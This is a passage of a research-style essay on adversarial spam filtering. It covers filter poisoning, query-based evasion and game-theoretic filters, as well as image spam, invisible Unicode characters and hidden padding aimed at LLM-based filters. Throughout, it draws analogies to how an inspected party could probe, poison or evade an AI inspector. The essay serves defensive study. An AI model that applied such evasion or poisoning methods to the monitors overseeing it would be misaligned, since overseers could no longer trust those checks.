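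He also expected personal filters to make testing very slow. By 2003 a company was offering to run mail through SpamAssassin and tell the sender whether it would be blocked. A spammer can test a message against a filter like that on a desktop computer and keep adjusting it until it passes. If all filters are different, each adjustment requires another test mailing, and the result applies to only one recipient.

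In one experiment, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a hidden remote image that showed whether the message had reached the inbox. He found a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. At that rate, a spammer would need ten billion test messages to find such words for a million people. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a list that would get 10 million messages past a shared filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Turning off remote images also removed the feedback that Graham-Cumming had relied on.

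None of these experiments compared personal and shared filters on the same mail, so the case for personal filters still rests mostly on argument. Personal filters also need enough labelled mail from each user. Lowd and Meek used a shared filter because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one. Graham suggested giving new users a ready-made filter, but it would be the same for everyone until they had trained it.

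If many states or companies agree to use one AI inspector and insist on verifying that they all have the same model, the inspector is like Hotmail's shared filter. If one party finds a way to evade it, the same method would probably work for the others.

### The price of constant retraining

A filter that learns from incoming mail is trained partly on messages written by spammers. Poisoning a detector means adding misleading examples to the data used to retrain it. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) distinguishes attacks like this, which change what a classifier learns, from attacks on a classifier that has finished training.

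Early attempts at poisoning looked impractical. Graham-Cumming flooded a Bayesian filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which diluted the evidence against genuine spam words. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The attack also worked only if the filter retrained automatically on its own classifications, and deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records would have defeated it.

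*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free Bayesian filter with more than 700,000 downloads, meant to make it flag so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off. The attacker sends messages filled with words common in legitimate mail, and doesn't need to alter a label or break into anything. The user or the filter correctly labels the messages as spam, and after retraining the filter treats those ordinary words as evidence of spam.

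A made-up example shows why a few messages can do so much damage. Suppose the training set contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. SpamBayes compares the two shares, 0.1% and 1%, and gives the word a spam score of about 0.09 (before a small correction for rare words). After 101 attack messages containing "invoice" are added, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a word that occurs in half of all legitimate mail would hardly change. The attack has the most effect on the scores of less common words, which are often the ones that make a personal filter effective.

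Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the archives of the energy company Enron. They then added attack messages containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which Nelson and colleagues considered enough to make it unusable. The 36% appears to include messages that SpamBayes marked "unsure", a third category that users still have to check by hand.

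The one percent figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were so long. Nelson and colleagues counted 6.4 times as many words in 204 attack messages as in all the original mail. Each attack message was therefore about 300 times as long as an average message, and a limit on length would have stopped the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks but did not test this.

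The length also helps explain why training on padded spam repaired the filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment but wrecked SpamBayes in this one. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers added at most 100 words to a message, all from a list of 1,000, so retraining could discount those words and leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. The Usenet list, by contrast, covered nearly all the words people write. Graham-Cumming describes an intermediate case from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

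Poisoning can also target a single email. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor tries to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that contains the rival's name and products. In their simulation, the attacker had a one-in-two chance of guessing each word of the target email. After 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. In a larger attack, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, although there were only 20 of them.

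They proposed two defenses. The first tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, checks both versions on 50 other messages, and rejects the new message if it does too much harm. The test caught all the attack messages with long word lists and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message caused an average of at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The gap is not wide, and an attacker with a shorter word list might get under the limit. The test failed against attacks aimed at one particular email because the damage appears only when that email arrives. When the paper came up on the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he was probably already doing something similar by intuition when he chose training messages by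 hand.

The second defense recalculates the filter's thresholds from recent mail, on the theory that poisoning raises the scores of spam and legitimate messages alike. With this defense, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", which would have left users to sort the spam themselves.

An AI inspector could face a worse version of this problem. A spammer sends only part of the mail a victim receives, but an inspected party produces nearly all the material the inspector sees at its site. If the operators retrain the inspector on that material, the party could influence far more than 1% of the examples. Retraining only on examples from elsewhere would avoid this, but the inspector would then learn little about how that party's code and records change.

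### Old weaknesses in neural filters

Many newer filters use neural networks, most of which take word order and context into account. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six such filters on old public email collections and then altered the test messages. The table gives the accuracy of four of the filters on the Enron collection. The dense network is the simplest design, the LSTM reads text in sequence, and DistilBERT is a small language model pretrained on a large body of general text.

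| Change to the test messages | Dense network | LSTM | Transformer | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| An innocent sentence added to spam | 91.2% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 92.2% |
| Selected words replaced by synonyms | 96.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Extra letters inserted in selected words | 79.4% | 64.4% | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Selected words replaced by an unknown token | 81.1% | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% |

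Adding an innocent sentence did fairly little harm, but one sentence is much less padding than the dozens of words Lowd and Meek's attackers usually needed. Misspelling words did far more harm. Graham had expected Bayesian filters to cope with misspelt words because they would soon learn that the misspelling was itself a sign of spam. The neural filters could not learn this because Hotoğlu and colleagues did not retrain them between altering the words and measuring the result.

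Feedback from the filter still mattered. The attacker chose the words by scoring each one with the LSTM, and the choices also worked against the other filters. When the attacker chose words in either of two other ways and inserted letters, the LSTM stayed about 96% accurate. These were research models given only cleaned-up text, with no links or numbers, so the figures do not show how Gmail or Outlook would perform.

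Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly. The other five filters scored between 32% and 46%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Concept drift may account for much of the failure, because those filters were trained on mail roughly twenty years old, and one of the new spam messages offered a free iPhone 11.

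## Adversarial classification: spam filtering as a game

A filter that retrains on padded spam can only respond to tricks that spammers have already used. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game, worked out how a rational spammer would disguise each message, and adjusted the filter in advance. Earlier methods for coping with concept drift did not account for drift that depends on the filter itself.

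### Three moves

Both sides have payoffs. The filter's owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each error, with a heavier penalty for false positives. The spammer gains from each delivered message but pays for each change to it, because changes take effort or make the message worse at selling something. People who send legitimate mail change nothing. The game then has three moves:

1. The filter's makers train a naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail, as if no spammer would react.
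2. For each message this filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. If the changes cost less than a delivery is worth, the spammer makes them. Otherwise the message goes out as it is.
3. The filter's makers work out what the spammer will do and recalculate how common each possible message is among spam.

For the third move, the new probability of a message *x′* among spam is

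P_new(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes *x′* itself if the spammer would leave it alone. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

Suppose a filter looks at only two words, "prize" and "agenda". "Prize" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "agenda" in 10% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail. If the words are independent, as naive Bayes assumes, 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages divide as follows.

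| Words in the message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prize" only | 720 | 60 | 12 |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| "Agenda" only | 20 | 360 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 180 | 540 | 0.33 |

Suppose the owner gains 1 from each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message and loses 10 for each flagged legitimate one. Blocking a message is better than delivering it only if the odds of spam are above (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. The filter therefore blocks messages that contain "prize" but not "agenda" and delivers everything else.

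A delivered message is worth 20 to the spammer. Adding a word lowers that value by 1, and removing "prize" lowers it by 25 because the message would no longer mention what it offers. Either change would get the 720 blocked messages through, but only adding a word is worthwhile, so the spammer adds "agenda" to all of them. If the filter's makers foresee this, they will expect 800 spam messages with both words and 40 legitimate ones. The odds of spam are now 20 to 1, so the filter should block that combination. It should also start delivering messages with "prize" alone, because no spammer would send one.

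| Filter | What the spammer sends | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Owner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original spam | 280 | 60 | 0.39 |
| Original | Spam with "agenda" added | 1,000 | 60 | −0.33 |
| Recalculated | Spam with "agenda" added | 200 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Recalculated | Original spam | 920 | 40 | −0.14 |

The recalculated filter does better against disguised spam than the original did against undisguised spam, because the disguise is now evidence of spam. But it does badly if the spammer doesn't disguise the spam.

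Finding the set of changes that takes the least effort is much harder when there are thousands of words. Dalvi and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computing, but their approximation took an average of about half a second or less per email.

### The experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on two small collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages.

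A delivery was again worth 20 to the simulated spammer, who could make one kind of change in each test. In the first test, each added word reduced that value by 1, which allowed about 20 words. In the second, each added character reduced it by 0.1, which allowed about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and each replacement reduced the value by 1. The penalty for flagging a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam each filter missed.

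| Spam and filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spam, ordinary filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, ordinary filter | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, recalculated filter | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added characters, ordinary filter | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added characters, recalculated filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms, ordinary filter | 408 | 413 | 414 |
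| Synonyms, recalculated filter | 164 | 196 | 229 |

The ordinary filter flagged one or two legitimate messages in every test, while the recalculated filter flagged only one, in the synonym test with the lowest penalty. On Email-Data, the ordinary filter did so badly against disguised spam that its average payoff was negative.

These gains are large, but Dalvi and colleagues generated the disguises with the same procedure that the filter used to predict them. The filter's predictions were therefore always right, and the experiment has no equivalent of the last row in the two-word example. The results show how much correct predictions help, but not how likely a filter's makers are to predict spammers' disguises correctly.

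### When both sides keep moving

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, allowing the spammer only to add words. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and picked the best words to add against that model. The recalculated filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values.

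The cycle happened because the innocent words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. In the next round they were rare in spam again, which made them useful again.

This cycle is probably not inevitable, because each round's model learned only from that round's mail. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) kept the earlier disguises in the training data. Their procedure trains a filter, has a simulated attacker find disguises that beat it, adds the new ones to the data and repeats until there are no new ones. When it finished, it had usually taken 5 to 20 rounds. Li and colleagues prove that, once the procedure finishes, the filter's loss on the enlarged training set is at least as large as its loss against the simulated attacker on the original training mail. The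 proof does not cover a real attacker who finds better disguises than the simulated one.

In the two-word example, a filter trained on both kinds of spam would block every message containing "prize". It would miss 200 spam messages whether or not the spammer added "agenda", and no change would be worth the spammer's money. It would also flag 100 legitimate messages instead of 40 or 60. Its average payoff would be 0.25, which is less than the 0.58 from a correct forecast but much better than the two negative payoffs from a wrong one. Li and colleagues report that their procedure did little harm to overall accuracy, so the harm may be smaller in real filters, which use many more words.

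A filter can also avoid the cycle by choosing between rules at random, so that the spammer can't be sure which one is in use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) formally justifies this approach. Random choice would be awkward for an AI inspector, since a compliant party might be accused partly by chance.

### What each side would have to know

The model assumes that both sides know a great deal. The filter's makers must know how much a delivered message is worth to the spammer and how much each change to a message costs. The spammer must know every probability in the original filter, but must not suspect that the makers have anticipated the disguise. The original training data must also be free of tampering. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess about the other.

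*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a filter's assumption about the spammer is wrong. The test used 4,601 emails and a simulated spammer who could add one word to each spam message. One filter used an exact value for the spammer's estimate of the chance that a message would be blocked, and the other used a range of values. When the spammer's actual estimate was close to the assumed one, the two filters performed about equally well, provided the range was not too wide. As the estimate moved away, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 87% throughout.

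This uncertainty seems manageable, but Naveiro and colleagues varied only one quantity and centred the errors on the true value. Real defenders may not know where to centre their guesses. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) ran into this difficulty in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, which used four collections of real email from 1999 to 2010, sorted by date. Their model has a parameter for the penalty spammers incur by changing their mail. They trained filters on samples from the oldest 2,000 messages in each collection and tried to estimate the parameter from the next 2,000. Changing its value made almost no difference to performance on those messages, so they could not tell which value was right, although the model's parameters had a much stronger effect on later mail. They concluded that even the newest training data differed too much from future mail.

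Brückner and colleagues also looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues had mostly avoided this because the number of possible filters grows too quickly with the number of words, and because a real opponent may not play perfectly. Brückner and colleagues found conditions under which their game has exactly one equilibrium. When they violated the conditions by a factor of 8 or 16, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria. If the filter's makers prepare for one equilibrium and the spammer plays another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

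The model also leaves out deterrence, which matters more for an AI inspector than for a spam filter. When a message was blocked, the simulated spammers of 2004 lost only what they had spent on changing it. If detection carried a penalty of 100, the model's spammer would spend up to 120 on a disguise instead of 20, because the model doesn't let it send nothing. An inspected party can instead keep the rules. Dalvi and colleagues listed deterrence among the extensions they had not yet studied.

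### A spammer who sees only verdicts

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that spammers rarely know a filter's contents. Their attacker has much less information. It starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and it can submit others to see the verdicts. It also knows which features the filter might use and how much each change to a message would reduce its value to the spammer. The attacker tries to find a message that gets through with little loss of value, which may require learning only a small part of the filter.

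Their main results concern linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters work this way. If features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The best attack changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost.

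Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. But the attacker doesn't need to decide this for every word. If all changes count equally, an attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the ideal spam message, again using a manageable number of queries. The attacker starts from a message that passes and repeatedly removes one difference from the ideal message, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still passes. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step is possible, the number of remaining differences is at most twice the minimum.

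Lowd and Meek tried this 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. They used the same two filters as in their padding study, both trained on Hotmail users' messages. The last column shows how long the median number of queries would take at one query per second.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median changes to the message | Median queries | Most queries | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
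| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 3 days |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 | 33 hours |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 | 7 hours |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 3 hours |

The median cost was within 17% of the minimum, and the highest was no more than 50% above it. A short word list worked nearly as well as a full dictionary and needed about a tenth of the queries. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

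The times are rough estimates. A spammer could shorten them by running queries in parallel, as Lowd and Meek suggested on a conference poster, or by testing messages on a private copy of the filter.

Some classifiers are provably hard to learn this way. If a filter passes only two particular messages and the attacker knows the one that suits them less, finding the better one takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Such a filter would be useless for email, where people write whatever they like, but the example suggests that checks that accept only a few approved forms would be harder to probe than checks that look for signs of wrongdoing.

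### Swapping one word for another

How much a spammer loses by changing part of a message also depends on whether a substitute would serve the same purpose. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argue that earlier models overestimated this loss because they treated every change as harmful to the spammer. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features of a message but hardly affects its meaning.

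Designers of machine learning classifiers often remove features that contribute little, because a classifier with too many may learn chance patterns in its training data. In spam filtering, this standard practice can leave a gap for spammers to exploit. Suppose "money" occurs in 30% of spam and "cash" in 3%, and both are rare in legitimate mail. To keep the filter compact, a designer might keep "money" and drop "cash". The filter would lose very little accuracy on old mail, but a spammer could then switch to "cash", which the filter would ignore.

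Li and Vorobeychik tested naive Bayes, a neural network and two kinds of support vector machine (a common type of classifier) on Enron email, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements. They varied the number of features and simulated an attacker who could make only a limited number of queries and changes. On the Enron mail, the classifiers tended to need more features to reach their lowest error when there was an attacker. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and larger groups of interchangeable features made it worse.

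Li and Vorobeychik proposed two remedies. The simpler one treats interchangeable features as a single feature, so "money" and "cash" count as the same evidence. It often did much better than earlier game-based methods on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The other chooses the filter's weights by computing how each of many simulated attackers would respond, and it had the lowest error on all three collections. When the attackers had more queries, it used more features. Li and Vorobeychik thought it could handle problems of realistic size, but two years later Li and colleagues put its limit at 10 to 30 features.

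Grouping features requires knowing which ones are interchangeable. That is feasible for synonyms and misspellings, but Li and Vorobeychik also mention Unix commands, several of which can display or copy the same file. An AI inspector that reads code would face far more equivalents than a spam filter does, because programmers can write the same procedure in many ways.

### From rounds to days

Game models measure time in rounds, which have no fixed length. Each round lasts until the evader has learned enough about the current filter to beat it. Judging by Lowd and Meek's query counts, this would probably have taken a determined spammer hours or days with the linear filters of 2005.

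Frequent retraining helps only if it makes the spammer's knowledge obsolete. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge to defeat a classifier today would be "of any use tomorrow" if the filter retrained often, and left the question open. If retraining changes only a few weights, the spammer can start from yesterday's disguise and should find a new one quickly. Daily retraining may therefore make much less work for the spammer than a full new search each day.

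Retraining also has to wait for labels. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak solution because evasion tends to be quick, while labelling large numbers of messages is expensive. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a defender who updates after every decision and loses very little while learning. However, this defender receives feedback after each decision, and a spam filter does not.

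Anticipation could shorten the response time because the simulated attacker supplies labelled examples before a real attacker appears. It should also make each release last longer, since the easiest disguises would no longer work. But it covers only the kinds of change the designers modelled. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, for example to add features between rounds, and hoped only to make that work faster and cheaper. Twenty years later, *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) still gives spam filtering as an example of a defense that may need constant updating.

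None of these experiments tested an anticipating filter against live spammers. In nearly all of them, a program simulated the spammer, and Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* likewise used synthetic data to evaluate a classifier trained for adversarial settings. Brückner and colleagues used real mail in date order, but its senders could react only to the filters of their own time. The experiments therefore leave untested whether spammers look for the disguise that takes the least effort, whether they return to old tricks once filters no longer detect them, and how many days an anticipating filter would stay effective.

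## Spam tricks that faded and sender controls that lasted

Archives of real spam, unlike simulated spammers, can show which tricks real spammers give up once filters detect them. Filter companies have also counted how often some tricks appeared each month. One of the best recorded is image spam, which puts the sales pitch inside a picture and leaves text-only filters almost nothing to analyze.

### The rise and fall of image spam

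IronPort, which sold spam filters, estimated that image spam grew from less than 1% of all spam in June 2005 to more than 12% in June 2006. *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006) reported a share of 21% by July 2006. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* reported IronPort's claim that 78% of image spam got past older filters. Storing fingerprints of known images didn't help much, because spammers' software varied the size, colours, background and fonts so that each picture looked new. Spam rose from under 55% of all email in September 2006 to 80% by the end of the year, and SC Media's *2 minutes on…New flood of spam* reports that experts largely blamed image spam.

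Image spam seems to have peaked in January 2007, though companies' estimates of its share differed. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) put it at nearly 52% of spam, while an IronPort manager quoted in iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* said 33%. Commtouch, another filter company, gave 30% for the first quarter, according to Silicon Republic's *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007*. Each company counted the mail that reached its own systems, which may explain much of the difference. Bhowmick and Hazarika repeat a figure of up to 85%.

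All the companies saw a steep fall afterwards. The table compares Symantec's estimates with those that Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, published on Securelist (2007). Symantec's figures for July to September come from ITWeb's *Spammers are changing tack* and *Spam on the rise* (both 2007) and Softpedia's *All, over the web* (2007).

| Month in 2007 | Image spam (Symantec) | Image spam (Kaspersky) | PDF spam (Symantec) |
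|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52% | – | – |
| March | 37% | – | – |
| April | 27% | 23% | – |
| May | 16% | 19.3% | – |
| June | 14.5% | 18.8% | First waves |
| July | 8% at its lowest | – | 2% to 8% |
| August | About 10% | – | Nearly 20% early on, under 1% by the end |
| September | 7% | – | – |

According to Symantec, image spam's share of all spam fell by about half in three months and by about half again in the next two. These figures measure how fast spammers abandoned the trick, not how well filters detected it. Securelist thought spammers probably abandoned it because many filters could by then process images effectively. Some filters used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text. Spammers responded by distorting the lettering, but Pinsent Masons' *Image spam and how to fight it* points out that the results looked appalling, a serious drawback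 in an advertisement.

Pictures also made the messages larger. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* reports Symantec's finding that 84% of image spam averaged 10 to 50 kilobytes, while most spam of any kind in the winter of 2007–08 was 2 to 5 kilobytes. A spammer with limited sending capacity could therefore send several text messages in place of one image message, so image spam was worth sending only while it got through much more often than text spam.

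In June 2007 spammers began putting advertisements in PDF attachments. Symantec described two versions. One looked like a professional stock newsletter and had none of the distortions that filters associated with image spam. The other contained an ordinary spam image and went to more than 30 million people between 17 and 27 June. PDF spam made up nearly a fifth of all spam in early August but had almost vanished by the end of the month, about eleven weeks after the June wave began. Image spam had taken a year and a half to reach its peak. Filter makers already had tools for examining attachments, which probably hastened the decline of PDF spam. Recipients also had to open the file to see the advertisement.

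Beating these tricks did not reduce spam. Symantec measured it at about 65% of email in May and June 2007, and at nearly 70% in August. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports that text and HTML messages replaced image spam, and Symantec's *Spam Monthly Report, June 2007* noted more messages with links to images stored elsewhere. Image spam came back in December 2013, when IBM recorded large amounts of it nearly every day from the 5th to the 16th and another surge from the 23rd.

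### Invisible characters in 2026

In February 2026 a spam operation began breaking up telltale words such as "funding" with an invisible character, a variation on an old trick. The character came from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. AI security researchers had drawn attention to that part in 2025 because it can carry instructions that an AI model can read but a person cannot see.

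Microsoft found the campaign with a signature written to catch such hidden instructions, but the sampled messages contained none. They offered business loans and credit lines, and used invisible characters only to break up words. This could also interfere with learned classifiers, because many of them split text into familiar pieces before classifying it, and an invisible character changes those pieces.

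The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million on 9 February. Volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and fell almost to nothing every weekend. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply again after 15 May, and low volumes continued into June.

On 9 February the messages used 148 sender domains, with names such as "digitalcapitalboost". TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* says all 148 names were built from 28 words, but Microsoft counted those words only in the 20 busiest domains. TNW also describes the date of the peak as unsettled, because a chart caption in Microsoft's post gives 11 February. That chart covers only the week before and the week after the campaign began, so the two dates do not conflict.

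The invisible characters seem to have failed as a disguise, at least against Microsoft's filter. It flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that did not depend on detecting those characters, such as the reputation of senders and links. It can also take a picture of a message and read it with OCR, a technique that filter makers used against image spam and that also helps against hidden characters. Microsoft sells this filter and does not say how many messages reached inboxes. One percent of the peak day's volume would be about 24,000.

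The characters also made the spam easier to recognise, because legitimate mail rarely contains them. The first version of Microsoft's signature produced false positives on the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining background matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers handling test messages.

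Image spam got past most older filters for more than a year, while Microsoft's filter could recognise this campaign without any new rule. The operators still used invisible characters for three months. The trick may have worked better against other filters, or they may not have been checking. Fortra, a security company, had described the wider operation in September 2025, before the invisible characters appeared, and Microsoft saw it continue sending spam after the operators dropped them. The wording changed, but Microsoft could identify the operation throughout the period it measured by the pattern of its sender names and the marketing service it used.

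### Which tricks die out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) looked for such patterns across a whole archive of spam, which averaged about 39,000 messages a month. They ran SpamAssassin on the messages and tracked how often each of 495 tests matched. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with a newer version of SpamAssassin and 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

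| What happened to the feature tested for | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It died out or nearly so | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| It persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| It fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

In each study, about half of the features died out. The other two rows differ considerably, partly because Pu and Webb never published their exact criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. Irwin and Friedman also had fewer than 3,400 messages a month, so they probably overstate how many features died out. A trick used in one of every 5,000 spam messages would be missing from their sample in about half of all months, and they did not count a feature as persistent if it was missing in the final month.

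A feature can also "die out" because spammers modify it slightly and the old test no longer matches. Irwin and Friedman suspected that every feature eventually dies out this way. Some last a long time, though. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), written by a SpamAssassin developer, uses a rule about the separators between the parts of a message to show that a successful public rule can last. The rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail.

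Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, also examined how the filters changed. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They turned off blocklists and other outside checks because they could not reconstruct what those checks would have returned years earlier.

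The new rules in each version matched less spam after its release, except in the 2009 version, which was probably too recent to show a decline. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to spammers adapting. Ordinary concept drift could produce a similar pattern, since developers write rules for spam they have already seen.

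It is hard to tell why a spam trick faded. Spammers often used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to disguise words, but they began to do so less at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb thought filters had driven the trick out, and Guerra and colleagues considered their own data consistent with that, because SpamAssassin introduced rules against it in 2004. But the decline started before those rules came out, so they cannot have caused it to begin, though other filters might have.

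Guerra and colleagues also compared how common individual features were before and after SpamAssassin began testing for them. A malformed message number that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. A spammer can keep using a detected trick if the message's total score stays below the threshold, and some spammers probably kept using old software.

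Five of the ten persistent features they list concern the name a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. One common sign was a name that looked like it belonged to a home internet connection, which suggests a spammer had hijacked someone's PC. The ten are only examples, and the growth of networks of hijacked computers may account for some of the increase. Still, the pattern fits the idea that spammers find it easier to change a message than to change the machines they send it from.

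### Why filters need their old rules

Guerra and colleagues then sorted the messages into four groups according to which versions of SpamAssassin would have flagged them.

| Share of all spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

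The newest version was the best overall, but it caught practically nothing in the last group, while the 2007 version caught a third of it. Most of the messages in that group came from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think an even older version had detected them well, and that developers left out the rules once such spam became rare. The 2009 version dropped 253 rules and added 92. Such messages became slightly more common again towards the end of the archive.

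A filter that flagged any message flagged by either of the last two versions would have caught about 92% of the archive, compared with 87% for the 2009 version alone. Guerra and colleagues recommended combining old and new filters but did not test the combination. Their archive contained no legitimate mail, so it cannot show how many false positives the extra rules would cause.

Old rules also matter when a filter works in an entirely new way. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (July 2026) describes phishing messages (fraudulent emails meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money) that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. Each also contained harmless text hidden from the recipient, such as stories or project notes with words like "puppy" and "rhythm". Lowd and Meek studied this kind of padding two decades earlier,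 but a language model can now write it.

Barracuda, which sells email security, had detected more than a million of these messages since April. A filter based on a large language model often processes the source of an email with no information about which parts are invisible, so the hidden text can change how it classifies the message's purpose. Someone has to train or instruct the filter to ignore such text. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, writes that ordinary email gateways have long been able to expose hidden text. Barracuda doesn't draw that contrast between gateways and language-model filters, and says the attackers wanted to fool both. It doesn't say how many messages got through.

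A simple rule that looks for hidden text would still be useful, because hidden content is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate email, according to Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*. A company that replaced its rule-based filter with a language model and threw the old rules away would have to learn about this trick again. The operators of an AI inspector could make the same mistake when they move it to a newer model. To avoid it, they would need to keep a collection of past evasions and test every new version on all of them, including those nobody has tried for years.

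### Blocking the sender

Public blocklists identify senders by the network address of the computer that delivers a message. Spammers can forge most of the routing information in a message, but they cannot easily forge this address because the sending and receiving computers have to exchange replies. Irwin and Friedman therefore relied only on the address that a trusted server had recorded to determine which countries their spam came from.

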